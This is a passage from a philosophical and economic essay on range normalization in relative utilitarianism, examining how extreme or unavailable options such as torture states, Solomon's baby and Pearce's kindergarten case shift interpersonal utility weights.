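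Börgers and Choo's proof requires at least three people, more than six times as many options as people, and no two people with identical preferences. They leave open whether a natural set of conditions would work for all vNM preferences. They stress that their conditions describe how a planner might choose, and do not defend these conditions as ethical requirements.

Karni and Weymark take a shorter route that considers only one set of preferences. They add an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's axioms. Under this condition, society is indifferent between two lotteries if two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. They measure strength on the 0–1 scale, which they acknowledge is a normative assumption. Equal weights follow because a gain of 0.3 for one person must exactly offset a loss of 0.3 for another. But the same argument would give variance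 normalization if we measured strength in standard deviations, so the choice of unit must be justified before the proof.

### What terrible options reveal

The best argument for letting unavailable options matter is that they carry information about how much people care. The kindergarten case, in which four children would each get an extra toy and a fifth would die, comes from Pearce's *Individual and Social Welfare* (2021). His original version has only two options. Pearce first hears only that four children prefer x and one prefers y, and he sides with the majority. Then a messenger tells him about the toys and the fatal illness, and he switches to y, although no child's preference has changed.

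Pearce points out that the independence condition does not apply to this example, because there is no third option to ignore. He changes his mind because he learns what the two outcomes would be like for the children. He also gives a version in which the messenger reports only the children's answers. The first four said they supposed x would be better and asked to go back to playing, while the fifth said that x would plunge her into a crisis from which she might never emerge. He again leans towards y.

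Neither version supports normalizing utilities over the menu alone, and doing so makes the extra toys win. The cure wins only if the normalization also includes the four unavailable deaths that Peitler and Schlag added.

Pearce has a separate argument against the independence condition. He imagines a sympathetic observer who has to rank the options but is told only how each person ranks them. Any set of rankings leaves open many possibilities for what the options would be like for people, and she has beliefs about these possibilities that she updates rationally. If she respects unanimous preferences and appoints no dictator, by Arrow's theorem she must violate the independence condition. Pearce concludes that every such observer has a use for the information that the condition would make her ignore.

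But his observer doesn't need to violate menu independence. Once she knows everyone's rankings, she has a single ranking of all the options, and it doesn't change when one of them disappears. In Arrow's story of the dead candidate, if a losing candidate dies, she keeps the same winner. If the winner dies, she still uses the voters' opinions of the winner as evidence about the others. Pearce's argument therefore supports the approach of the second theorem, in which preferences about unavailable options count but availability itself does not.

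It gives less support to range normalization in particular, because variance normalization also selects the cure in the six-option version of the kindergarten case. Each child dies under one option and does nearly equally well under the other five, so the children's utilities have almost equal standard deviations.

More importantly, Pearce treats what he learns as evidence, and its strength depends on his other beliefs. He notes that the fifth child might be so depressed that she barely prefers life to death, though he thinks this unlikely. Range normalization can't take that possibility into account. As long as death is her worst option and the others are nearly equal to her, her survival counts for almost a full point, however little she cares about it.

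The same problem arises with the torture state. Suppose Pearce's observer learns that Ana would accept at most a 1% risk of it to get the library instead of the car park, while Cy would accept a 50% risk to get the stadium instead of the library. This could be because Ana cares much less than Cy about what the town builds or because the torture state is much worse for her, and the observer can't tell which from their preferences. To defend range normalization as an estimate of how much people care, the observer would have to believe that the distance from worst to best is the same for both, so that the difference in the risks they accept comes entirely from how much they care about the plot. The observer would have good reason to doubt this if she knew that Cy would not be tortured in that state.

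Pearce also doubts that full knowledge of everyone's experience would settle such comparisons. He imagines a technology that reveals exactly what it is like to be Jane, who loves Bach, and to be her Dalmatian, Spot, who races around the apartment at dinnertime. Even then, he doubts that any two people would agree on whether they would rather be Jane or Spot.

An example that Pearce credits to the economist Piotr Dworczak is even less favourable to range normalization. Two women claim the same baby, and King Solomon proposes to cut it in half. The first woman would rather let the other have the baby than see it killed. The second would rather see it killed than let the first have it. Solomon gives the baby to the first woman. If their attitudes to the killing had been reversed, he would have given it to the second, although each would still have wanted the baby for herself. His decision depends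 on a terrible option that he doesn't choose, and it violates the independence condition.

Range normalization also uses the women's attitudes to the killing, but it reaches the opposite verdict. For the first woman, having the baby is worth 1, its death is worth 0, and letting the other woman have it is worth some number s in between. For the second, having the baby is worth 1 and letting the first woman have it is worth 0. Giving the baby to the first woman therefore scores 1, and giving it to the second scores 1 + s. The second woman gets the baby whatever s is. Variance normalization with equal shares gives the same verdict. (Pearce does not apply either rule to the story. These calculations are original.)

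Solomon is trying to find out who the mother is, and Pearce notes that the biblical story is about getting people to reveal what they know. Solomon's judgement therefore doesn't prove that the totals misstate how much each woman wants the baby. But he sees the first woman's horror at the killing as a sign that she is the mother. Range normalization counts the same horror against her, because it widens her range and so gives less weight to her preference for keeping the baby over losing it to the other woman.

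## Which options should count: the available, the possible or the acceptable

Solomon presumably never meant to cut the baby in half. If he leaves that option out and normalizes over the two awards he might actually make, each woman gives a full point to getting the baby herself, and they tie. If he includes it, the second woman wins. The women's preferences don't change, so the verdict depends on which options he normalizes over. These could be the options available now, all those that might ever arise, or only those that are morally acceptable.

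### Only the available options

A narrow normalization computes each person's unit separately for every menu, while a broad one computes it once, over all the menus that might arise. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* takes both terms from Amartya Sen. Ted Lockhart, who proposed range normalization for moral theories in 2000, meant the narrow kind. He wanted competing theories to have the same best and worst values in each situation a person faces.

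The narrow kind is easier to use. The town needs to know only how people feel about the options it can choose from, and torture affects nobody's weight unless it is one of those options. Peitler and Schlag recommend normalizing over the menu when a planner knows nothing about people's preferences outside it, or when nothing limits how good or bad things could get.

Even so, extremes can enter through small risks. Suppose each of the three buildings carries a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident to Ana, which she values at −990. This lowers the expected utility of each building by about 0.001, so her range over the buildings is still about 10. But if the normalizing set contains the outcomes that the buildings could lead to, her range is 1,000. Almost anything a town does carries some chance of killing somebody. A narrow set therefore keeps extremes out only if it lists the buildings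 and ignores what might follow from them. (This case and the others below about Ana, Ben and Cy are original derivations, not findings from the literature.)

The best-known objection to narrow normalization is that it can lead to cyclic choices. The appendix to *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves this with three moral theories and three options.

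| Option | Theory R | Theory S | Theory T |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The decision-maker has a credence of 0.4 in R and 0.3 in each of S and T. The example could also describe a town where 40 people have R's preferences, 30 have S's and 30 have T's. When only two options are available, each theory's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0. R and T prefer B to A, so B wins by 0.7 to 0.3. R and S prefer C to B, so C wins by 0.7 to 0.3. S and T prefer A to C, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4, and the three results form a cycle.

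Variance normalization gives the same results, because with two options every narrow rule of this kind reduces to a weighted majority vote, and majority votes can produce cycles. When all three options are available, C wins with 0.55, against 0.5 for B and 0.45 for A, but C loses to A if B is removed.

The same problem arises with the town's original preferences. Ana and Cy prefer the library to the stadium, Ana and Ben prefer the stadium to the car park, and Ben and Cy prefer the car park to the library. Suppose the town has a car park and considers one replacement at a time. It votes for a stadium, then a library, then a car park, each time by two points to one. It ends up with a car park again but has paid for three demolitions, so all three people are worse off than if it had done nothing.

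Putting all three buildings to a single vote would avoid this, but proposals don't always arrive together. Peitler and Schlag favour a fixed set for policy partly because policymakers often face a series of yes-or-no decisions. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord count the cycle as a reason to reject narrow normalization, though not necessarily a decisive one.

They give more weight to a different objection. A decision about whether to lie might matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian, but narrow range normalization can't reflect such differences, because it gives both theories one full point in every decision where they aren't indifferent.

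A narrow rule can be harsh on people because the result can depend on whether the council decides questions separately or together. Suppose the town has to choose the colour of a bench and decide whether to close a clinic. Ana depends on the clinic. Keeping it open is worth 99 to her, and a green bench is worth 1. Ben and Cy would each save a little tax if the clinic closed, which is worth 2 to each of them, and a blue bench is worth 8. If the council takes two votes, Ana loses both by two points to one, so the clinic closes and the bench is blue. If it takes a single vote on the four combinations, Ana's range is 100 and the others' ranges are 10. Keeping the clinic open then adds 0.99 to the total and closing it adds 0.4, so the clinic stays open and the bench is still blue.

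### Every option that might arise

A broad normalization prevents both problems. Each person's weight stays the same across menus, so the town has one ranking of all the options and its preferences can't form a cycle. If the three theories keep the units they have over A, B and C together, C beats A even when B is unavailable, because the difference between them is twice as large under R as under S or T. Ana's vote on the clinic can also count for more than her vote on the bench.

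The drawback is that options no one currently faces affect the weights. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested normalizing over all conceivable options, which include every heaven and hell that anyone can describe. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject the suggestion partly because the value of an option may depend on what else is available. In Sen's dinner example, taking an apple is rude only when it is the last one, so "taking an apple" has no single place in a list of everything conceivable. One could list the two cases separately, but then every option would need an entry for each menu that changed its value.

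Their own version works with menus. It computes each theory's range or variance on every menu the decision-maker might face and averages the results, using her prior probability of facing each menu. This makes rare extremes less powerful, even under range normalization. Take the version of the town in which Ana and Ben want the library, Cy wants the stadium, and the torture state is worth −990 to Ana and Ben and −10 to Cy. Suppose every menu contains the three buildings and a fraction π of the menus also contain the torture state. The expected ranges are

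10 + 990π for Ana and Ben, and 10 + 10π for Cy.

The stadium wins once Ana's expected range is more than 1.2 times Cy's, which happens when π exceeds about 1 in 490. If the ranges were taken over a single set containing the torture state, the stadium would win however unlikely that state was. Using expected ranges prevents this when π is small enough, but the protection is weak for people with ordinary fears. If Ana and Ben would accept at most a one-in-a-million chance of torture to get the library instead of the car park, the stadium wins once π exceeds about 2 in 10 million.

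Few people could say where a library lies in such a distribution. If the set runs from the worst conceivable world to the best, Ana has to say what fraction of that range separates a library from a car park. She may have no idea whether it is a millionth or a ten-millionth, and the first answer gives her ten times the influence of the second. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord accept that broad normalization is much harder to use, but reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, not a procedure for reaching it. That is a fair reply from philosophers stating a standard, but the town needs a procedure. The standard won't help it choose if its best guesses about Ana's range can be wrong by a factor of ten, because a factor of 1.2 decides between the library and the stadium.

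The difficulty is smaller when the subject limits the options. In Peitler and Schlag's example of prices for students and adults, the normalizing set stops at a price of zero, which is what the good costs to make. That boundary is debatable, since firms sometimes sell at a loss, but one can choose a pricing policy without settling it exactly. If the two groups are equally large and demand keeps following the same straight lines, extending the set below zero changes the verdict only once it includes paying each customer more than about $214 to take a unit. The library and torture examples have no comparable range of options over which the answer stays the same.

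### A set that is feasible and just

In *Intergenerational Equity and the Discount Rate for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Mertens and Rubinchik (2006) quote Dhillon and Mertens's 1999 article as limiting the "universal" set to "all alternatives that are feasible and just", which is narrower than everything conceivable. For government decisions, Mertens and Rubinchik take the set to contain every policy that any agency might consider, not just the proposals currently under discussion.

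Their application shows how much these limits can matter. They ask how far a government should discount benefits to later generations. In their simplest model, consumption per person grows at a rate γ, and someone who consumes c has utility

u(c) = c^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ),

where ρ measures aversion to risk. If ρ is 3, an extra dollar is worth an eighth as much to someone who consumes twice as much. Adding up these utilities with equal weights makes the discount rate on future consumption ργ, because later generations are richer. With growth of 2–2.5% a year and ρ at 3, that is 6–7%, which Mertens and Rubinchik consider much too high for a rule that claims to treat generations equally.

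They then range-normalize each generation's utility. They assume that policies can raise or lower consumption by the same percentages in every generation. When ρ is above 1, moving across that band makes less difference to the utility of a richer generation, so its range is shorter and its weight is larger. The weights grow at a rate of (ρ − 1)γ, and the discount rate falls to

ργ − (ρ − 1)γ = γ,

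or 2–2.5%.

The discount rate returns to nearly ργ if the set also includes a collapse that would leave any generation with a tenth of today's consumption. (This extension is an original derivation.) With ρ at 3, the gap between that level and ordinary prosperity makes up nearly all of every generation's range, so the ranges are almost equal and later generations lose their extra weight. If growth is 2%, a benefit of $1 million a century from now is worth about $135,000 today without the collapse in the set and about $2,500 with it. Mertens and Rubinchik's set leaves the collapse out, since no agency would propose it, but a reader who thought "universal" meant everything possible would include it and get the lower figure.

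Limiting the set to options that are just would also remove the torture state, and with it the reason why Ana and Ben lost the library. But an option can be just and still be extreme, as a lawful quarantine can be for the person inside. Suppose the set includes a quarantine that puts Ana and Ben one more unit below the car park for each day it lasts, while Cy doesn't mind it. If the quarantine in the set lasts one day, the library still wins. If it lasts two days, the library ties with the stadium, and if it lasts three, the library loses. A test of justice also wouldn't exclude bliss that everyone could share. If engineers found a way to provide it, it would become feasible as well, and people's weights in the choice between a library and a stadium would then change.

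Excluding monstrous options can also remove useful information. In the kindergarten case, the cure beats the extra toys only because the normalizing set includes options in which the four healthy children die. A decent planner might refuse to consider those options, but if she excludes them, the toys win. She could rightly object that letting the fifth child die for the sake of some toys is monstrous too, but then she would be deciding the case by excluding that option, not by adding up utilities.

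The main problem with limiting the set to acceptable options is that the planner needs a moral judgement to exclude torture, and normalization was supposed to set people's weights without one. If she excludes torture because it would harm Ana much more than a stadium would benefit Cy, she is comparing their interests directly, and it is unclear why she should not do the same for the remaining options instead of using normalization.

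She might instead exclude torture because it violates people's rights, however much or little they mind. This judgement doesn't compare anyone's utilities, so she can still claim to avoid interpersonal comparisons, but she can no longer claim to rely on preferences alone. It also only gives her a reason not to choose torture, which she already had no intention of choosing. She still needs a reason why people's attitudes to torture shouldn't help to set their units. For example, a judge who refuses to cut a baby in half may still learn something from how two women react to the idea.

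### What everyone would accept

A planner could try to avoid the moral judgement by asking what the people themselves would accept. Peitler and Schlag do this for bargaining, where each person can refuse a deal and fall back on some outside option. They include only the options that everyone finds at least as good as that fallback. If dᵢ is person i's utility from the fallback and mᵢ is the most she could get from an option in this set, her normalized utility for option x is

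(uᵢ(x) − dᵢ) / (mᵢ − dᵢ).

They argue that a fair compromise should ignore options to which people would never agree.

Suppose the plot stays empty if Ana, Ben and Cy can't agree, and all three value an empty plot at 0. Everyone would refuse the torture state, so it no longer counts as an option. With only the buildings left, each person's range is 10, and the library wins in the version where Ana and Ben both want it.

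Bliss is less predictable. If Ana's private bliss is worth 1,000 to her and exactly 0 to the others, it stays in the set because nobody has a reason to refuse it, and her range is 1,000. If it cost Ben or Cy a single cent, it would drop out and her range would be 10. Her weight in the choice between buildings can change a hundredfold because of a cost that nobody would notice.

The method also works only if the fallback is tolerable. If failing to agree led to the torture state, that state would become everyone's zero point, and Cy, who fears it least, would get the stadium. Testing what people would accept excludes terrible options only when people have something better to fall back on.

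### Who draws up the list

Yves Sprumont developed a form of relative utilitarianism in 2019 for choices between acts whose results are uncertain. According to Peitler and Schlag, society's preferences in his version can depend on a set of relevant outcomes, which is given as part of the problem rather than derived from the axioms. This set can't be taken directly from the menu, because the menu contains acts rather than outcomes. If the town builds on a flood plain, "build the library" is an act, while a dry library and a flooded one are outcomes, and someone has to decide whether the flooded one is relevant.

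Peitler and Schlag object that, without further restrictions, a planner could justify nearly any decision by choosing the relevant set to fit. In the town example, she would need to change the set very little. The table uses the three people's original preferences, under which Ana most wants the library, Ben the stadium and Cy the car park. Each added outcome lies within the utility range of everyone not named.

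| Outcome added to the relevant set | Library | Stadium | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| One that Ana values at −2.5 | 1.6 | 1.52 | 1.7 |
| One that Cy values at −10 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

The planner can get whichever building she likes by adding at most one outcome. More generally, she can set people's weights in any proportions she wants by adding outcomes that are bad enough for the right people. Any option on the Pareto frontier has the highest total, or ties for it, under some set of positive weights. So she can justify anything except a dominated option, without having to say that she cares more about one person than another.

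To prevent this, Peitler and Schlag advise planners to use either the menu or the set of all possible options, and nothing in between. They prefer the menu for bargaining and the larger set for public policy. This rules out adding a flood for one decision and dropping it for the next. But a planner still has to decide whether she is arbitrating a bargain or making policy, and a dispute among three residents over a public plot could be either. She also has to decide what is possible. In the kindergarten case, Peitler and Schlag supply the four deaths that make the cure win. Most readers will agree with the result, but before seeing what difference the number made, few would have objected to a list with three deaths or five.

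Fixing one set of options in advance for all of a government's decisions would make it harder to choose the set to produce a particular winner, but the set still wouldn't be neutral. Including an outcome that Ana dreads and Cy doesn't mind would lower Ana's weight in every decision, even if the people who chose the set knew nothing about either of them.

### Dividing an endowment

Segal considers only how a society should divide what it owns, which avoids the need to list outcomes. A 1996 working paper version defines a social policy as a rule that assigns an allocation to every possible endowment, large or small. Each person's best outcome is to receive everything. If we take receiving nothing as everyone's worst outcome, each person's weight is the inverse of the difference in that person's utility between the two.

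The endowment limits the options in this model, so the worst point has a clear meaning that doesn't depend on anyone imagining torture or bliss. But it can still be an extreme option. Suppose Ana and Cy share a stock of food and one bicycle, and there is enough food for both. Ana would starve without the food, while Cy could eat with relatives. The food is worth 990 to Ana and 10 to Cy, and the bicycle is worth 10 to each. With everything, Ana would have 1,000 and Cy would have 20, so after normalization the bicycle adds 0.01 to the total if Ana gets it and 0.5 if Cy does. Cy gets the bicycle because Ana needs the food so much, even though nobody proposes to take the food away from her and letting it rot would be worse for both of them than sharing it.

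If Ana and Cy each already owned enough food and only the bicycle were up for division, they would have equal claims. Someone therefore has to decide what belongs to society and what already belongs to them. The same question arises about their labour. If Cy's labour is part of the endowment, then Ana's best outcome includes owning it, and Cy's worst outcome is to work for nothing. Most people would leave labour out because slavery is unjust.

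## Whether equal ranges are true comparisons, fair weights or a convention

Whether Ana is wronged when the depot or the torture state lowers her weight depends on what equal ranges are for. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* distinguishes three purposes. Equal ranges might be a true comparison, if everyone's best option is equally good for them and everyone's worst equally bad. They might be a fair way to give everyone equal say, even if some people have more at stake than others. Or there might be no fact about how different people's utilities compare, and equal ranges would then be a convention that lets people reach an agreement, as in range voting. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord don't choose among the three, and they disagree with one another about whether equal say bears on how moral theories really compare.

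### Equal ranges as true comparisons

Giving everyone an equal range over the menu can't always yield true comparisons of how much people have at stake, because the comparisons change with the menu. In the town where Ana and Ben want the library and Cy wants the stadium, one of Cy's units counts for as much as one of Ana's when the menu contains only the buildings, but 50 times as much when it also includes the torture state. Neither person has changed, so at most one of these comparisons is correct.

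A fixed normalizing set avoids the contradiction, but it needs a reason to think that the two ends of the range are equally good and equally bad for everyone. The philosopher Daniel Hausman offered one in a 1995 article in *Mind*, though he did so in order to attack the theory that it rests on. This is the preference-satisfaction theory, on which a person's life goes well to the extent that the world is as she prefers. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, a critical note on Hausman's article, sets out his argument in three premises:

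1. The only way to compare how well different people's preferences are satisfied is the zero-one rule.
2. The zero-one rule is unfair.
3. A theory of well-being is untenable if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons between people.

It follows that well-being is not preference satisfaction. *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Grilo 2026) gives the steps behind the first premise in an AI-written summary of the article. Hausman called the summary accurate.

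On the theory Hausman attacks, a utility is only a number for an option's place in someone's ranking, not an amount of pleasure. If we know only how his two characters, Ira and Jill, rank their options, we can identify the top and bottom of each list, but we can't compare the places in between. Counting the options above and below doesn't help, because the count depends on how finely we divide them, and once we include lotteries there are infinitely many on both sides of any middling option. vNM utilities add distances to the order. If these utilities have no upper or lower limit, the distance to either end is infinite and comparison is still impossible. If they have limits, an option's place is the fraction of the way it lies from bottom to top, and the zero-one rule compares those fractions.

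Hausman argues that, on this theory, the bottom of Jill's ranking can't be worse for her than the bottom of Ira's is for him, because neither has any satisfied preferences there. He also imagines that Jill is at the top of her ranking when her preferences change to match Ira's, and that she is at the top of the new ranking too. Her preferences are fully satisfied before and after, so the theory implies that she is exactly as well off as she was. Anyone who places Ira's top above Jill's has to say that the change made her better off.

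Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord reject Hausman's claim that the zero-one rule is the only possible one, because variance normalization and several other rules also yield comparisons. But offering another rule isn't enough to answer him. When two people's ranges differ in standard deviations, variance normalization must treat either their best options or their worst as unequal, and on the preference-satisfaction theory nothing could make them unequal.

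A better answer is that some preferences are simply stronger than others. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, suggest this as one of two routes still open to the theory. We say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than a second child does. If this is a basic fact about the children, not a fact about where ice cream comes in their rankings, Jill's worst option could frustrate stronger preferences than Ira's does. Hausman would say this brings in something besides preference satisfaction. So his first premise depends on whether preferences have a strength that we can compare between people and that their rankings don't determine.

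Greaves and Lederman also leave open a second route, which bases the comparison on the structure of each person's ranking. They place Hausman's rule in this group. They argue against a third route, which uses preferences about whose life to lead, such as whether Makena would rather be herself eating meat or be Laurence, with his tastes, eating fish. Fully informed people may answer such questions differently because they value different things. If the theory allows those disagreements, it can compare very few lives. If it requires all rational people to agree, what counts as rational for one person depends on what everyone else would prefer.

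### What Hausman does with the result

Hausman's rule sets the ends of Jill's scale at the best and worst things she has ever conceived of, whether or not they are available. Relative utilitarianism over a menu instead uses the best and worst options on the menu. Under Hausman's rule, adding an option Jill has already thought of does not change her scale, so menu dependence does not defeat this version.

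But Ana's scale now depends on what she has imagined, as it depended before on the menu. Suppose the worst thing she has imagined is the torture state, at −990, and the best is the library, at 10. When the town builds the library, she is at the top of her scale. If a novel then gives her the idea of a bliss state worth 1,000, the same library puts her only about halfway up, at 1,000/1,990. The step from car park to library also shrinks, from a hundredth of her range to about a two-hundredth. (The calculations in this section are original unless a source is named.) Hausman concedes that his rule counts people as worse off if they are good at imagining bliss, and better off if they are good at imagining misery. He regards this as an objection to the preference-satisfaction theory, not to his account of what the theory implies.

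Sen, John Rawls and others had earlier objected to the zero-one rule on the grounds that two people at the same point on their scales need not be equally well off. Hausman agrees, and concludes that being well off must be something other than having one's preferences satisfied.

Equal ranges can easily conflict with ordinary judgements about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman take it as obvious that their own lives are better than the average slave's in ancient Rome. But a slave who has watched crucifixions and hopes only for lighter work may be nearer the top of his scale, and so count as better off, than a senator who dreams of becoming a god. A commenter on Grilo's post objects that a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best would count as much as a human's, if bacteria have preferences at all.

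Rough comparisons of this kind are enough to reject some of the rule's results. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, points out that we can say a safe, healthy person is better off than someone in a concentration camp, even if we can't rank two people in similar circumstances. He also recalls Sen's question of whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. In the town, a stadium with a 16% risk of the torture state beats a safe library only if one of Cy's units is worth more than about 48 of Ana's or Ben's. With the torture state in the set, range normalization makes one of Cy's units worth 50 of theirs. A planner can doubt that figure without a precise scale of well-being, since Cy would gain a building and the other two might be tortured.

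Weintraub does not accept the first premise or Hausman's use of the third. She argues that if a theory of well-being must yield acceptable comparisons, the same requirement can undermine other plausible theories. Greaves and Lederman are closer to Hausman, and hold that the preference-satisfaction theory should be rejected if it can neither explain the obvious comparisons nor explain them away. Hausman has since given simpler reasons for rejecting the theory. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) note that people often prefer things for other people's sake, and that false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them.

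Hausman's argument is therefore of little use to someone who wants the total to measure well-being. If well-being is preference satisfaction, he may have shown that equal ranges are correct, but only by accepting comparisons that almost nobody believes. If well-being is something else, his argument no longer applies, because two people whose preferences are fully satisfied may still be unequally well off.

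### Equal ranges as a best guess

A weaker claim is that equal ranges are the best estimate for a planner who doesn't know how much anyone has at stake. Coakley (2015), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of the Good*, defends this general approach, though not range normalization itself, with an example about string. Ten students each cut a piece of red string and a piece of blue. We learn only that seven students' red pieces are longer than their blue ones, and that the other three students' blue pieces are longer. We should think it more likely that the red pieces are longer in total. One student might have taken more string than all the others combined, but without evidence of this we have no reason to give that student's report extra weight.

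For the town, however, this principle doesn't determine which ranges to treat as equal. A planner who knows nothing about Ana and Cy might assume that they have equal ranges over the three buildings, or over the buildings and the torture state together. Given their preferences, these assumptions can't both be true, yet her ignorance supports both.

Evidence overrides Coakley's principle too, and the planner has some, since she knows that the torturers leave Cy unharmed. An estimate that changes whenever the list of options changes depends on something other than evidence, so menu dependence counts against this version as well.

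### Equal ranges as fair weights

Critics of the zero-one rule have mostly attacked it as a doubtful claim about how people's utilities compare. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, observe that its advocates, including John Isbell in 1959 and Segal in 2000, often meant it as a claim about fairness. They held that society should treat everyone's best option as equivalent and everyone's worst as equivalent, whatever each person gets out of them. Luce and Raiffa's example of a rich person and a poor person facing small gambles over a dollar tests this idea. If the only options are winning the dollar and not winning it, each person's gain counts for a full point.

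Sen doubted in 1970 that fairness picks out the zero-one rule. He noted that other scalings have "comparable symmetry", such as giving each person's worst option 0 and making their utilities for all the options add up to 1. Suppose Ana values the library at 10 and the stadium and car park at 0, while Ben values the library at 0 and the other two at 10. Under the zero-one rule, all three options tie with a total of 1. If each person's utilities must add up to 1 instead, the library wins with a total of 1, against 0.5 for each of the others.

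| Rule applied to both people | Library | Stadium | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst option 0, best option 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst option 0, utilities add up to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Best option 0, utilities add up to −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The zero-one rule produces a tie, Sen's alternative favors Ana, and its mirror image favors Ben. Each rule uses the same formula for both people, and the last two would favor the other person if Ana and Ben swapped preferences, so treating people alike is not enough to choose a rule. Reversing a ranking reveals the bias in those two rules, but range and variance normalization both pass that test.

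Robert Nozick's utility monster provides a more direct case for equal ranges. The monster gains so much more from every sacrifice than its victims lose that utilitarianism would give it everything. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* uses the monster to explain the fairness view. Even if its preferences really are that strong, one might think it unfair for it to get its way on everything, and so reduce its utilities before adding them up. Range normalization does this by setting the difference between its best and worst options to one point, the same as for everyone else.

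Some utilitarians doubt that the utility monster shows anything about fairness. *Negative Utility Monsters* suggests that we recoil from the monster because we can't imagine a life good enough to outweigh terrible losses to so many people, and Derek Parfit had earlier made a similar reply. If this explanation is right, our reluctance to give the monster resources doesn't show that strong preferences should count for less.

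If the unfairness is real, however, range normalization creates a different kind of utility monster. Suppose we could measure everyone's utility in a true common unit. Cy has narrow desires, so Cy's best option is only 10 units better than Cy's worst, while for each of 900 other people the difference is 10,000 units. A proposal would move Cy from worst to best and lower the utility of each of the others by 11 units, so each of them would lose more than Cy gains. But after normalization, Cy gains 1 point and the others together lose 900 × 11/10,000 = 0.99 points, so the proposal passes.

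Nozick's monster gains more than its victims lose, but Cy gains 10 units while the others lose 9,900. Cy's victory therefore hurts the 900 and also makes the total smaller in the true unit. The absolutist theory in which Sophie had 1% confidence is the monster's counterpart among moral theories. Equalizing ranges limits the influence people can gain from having huge stakes and raises the influence of people with tiny ones. The objection to the monster supports only the first of these.

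Ana's fear of torture is a harder test, because she is not greedy. One can defend her low weight over the library by treating influence as a budget. She and Cy each have one point, which each divides according to how much they care about each thing. With the torture state in the set, nearly all of Ana's point goes to avoiding it, while Cy has half a point left for the buildings. If she would rather have protection from torture than a library, it may be fair that she gets less say over the library.

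This would be a reasonable trade if it protected her. But if the town never considers torturing anyone, she has set aside nearly all her influence for a vote that never happens. And when the danger is real, the budget can still leave her unprotected, as it does with the stadium that carries a 16% risk of torture.

The rule favors cautious people in some cases and disfavors them in others, which makes it harder to say in what sense it is fair. Fleurbaey and Zuber point out that when utilities run from 0 at the worst income to 1 at the best, an extra dollar counts for more if it goes to the more cautious of two people below some income, and for less above it. Suppose one person's utility is proportional to her income and a more cautious person's is proportional to the square root of his. Both earn $50,000, and the normalizing set runs from nothing to $100,000. An extra $1,000 adds 0.01 to her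 utility and about 0.007 to his, so under the rule she should get it. If the set runs to $400,000, it adds 0.0025 to hers and about 0.0035 to his, so he should get it. Including torture reduced the cautious person's influence, but including great wealth raises it, even if neither person will ever be rich.

Menu dependence is a problem for the fairness view but doesn't refute it. A fair share can depend on what there is to share, though a depot that nobody wants adds nothing to share, so adding one shouldn't change anyone's weight. Fixing the set of options in advance solves this problem. The more serious objection to calling the weights fair is that the person with narrow desires would still outvote the other 900.

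### Equal ranges as a convention

The remaining possibility is that no fact determines how Ana's utilities compare with Cy's, though the town still has to decide what to build. List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, compares this problem with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that several incompatible translations of a language can fit everything its speakers do. People still translate, because long-standing conventions settle which scheme to use. List argues that we can settle comparisons of utility in a similar way, going beyond the evidence without choosing arbitrarily. We can either give moral significance to certain states or assume a fixed link between utility and something we can observe.

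Equal ranges could be a convention of the first sort, with each person's best and worst options as the significant states. But a translation is useful because it stays the same from one conversation to the next, and normalizing over the menu gives the town a scale that can change when options are added or removed.

Rossi, in *Two Platitudes About Interpersonal Comparisons*, says that we must settle what we are comparing before we ask whether the comparison is possible. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, answers that relative utilitarianism compares ratios between differences in a person's own welfare. On any scale, the step from car park to library takes up all of Ana's range over the buildings, and a hundredth of her range once we include the torture state. We can compare both fractions with Cy's without assuming a common unit. Baccelli quotes a 1967 remark by Arrow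 that irrelevant alternatives "may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons". Listing the torture state therefore replaces one true fraction with another, and people have to agree on which to add up.

Ana and Cy might agree to equal ranges because the rule is simple and nobody has to prove how much they suffer. If they didn't yet know which options would come up, or whose ranges those options would lengthen, each might expect to gain from the rule about as often as they lost. But Ana already knows that she fears torture far more than Cy does, and both can work out that including it would reduce her weight on the other options relative to his. Ana would therefore agree only to a set without torture, while Cy has reason to insist on including it.

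An open list also lets people manipulate the result. In the town's original version, Cy can get the car park chosen by proposing the depot, knowing that nobody will support it. Ana has no reason to accept a procedure that lets Cy deprive her of the library by adding an option they both oppose.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord give range voting as an example of this kind of convention. It is less vulnerable to the trick because voters choose their own scores. If Ana sees that the depot can't win, she can give both the depot and the car park 0, and the library keeps its lead of 1.6 to 1.5. But her scores then no longer reflect how she would choose between lotteries, and other voters can misstate their utilities too. If Ben, who likes the library least, raises his score for the car park from 0.5 to 1, the car park wins by 2 to 1.6.

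A convention is neither true nor false, so menu dependence can't refute it. But menu dependence does give people a reason to reject a convention that leaves the list of options open. If they fix the list before any proposals come in, this objection no longer applies, but Ana and Cy then have to agree on whether torture belongs on the list.

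## Normalizations designed to resist extreme options

If listing torture did not change Ana's and Cy's weights, they would not need to argue about whether it belongs on the list. Excluding it would prevent it from affecting their weights, but would require a moral judgement. Other proposals keep every option on the list and change how people's units depend on the list.

The version of the town in which Ana and Ben want the library and Cy wants the stadium makes a good test.

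| Option | Ana | Ben | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
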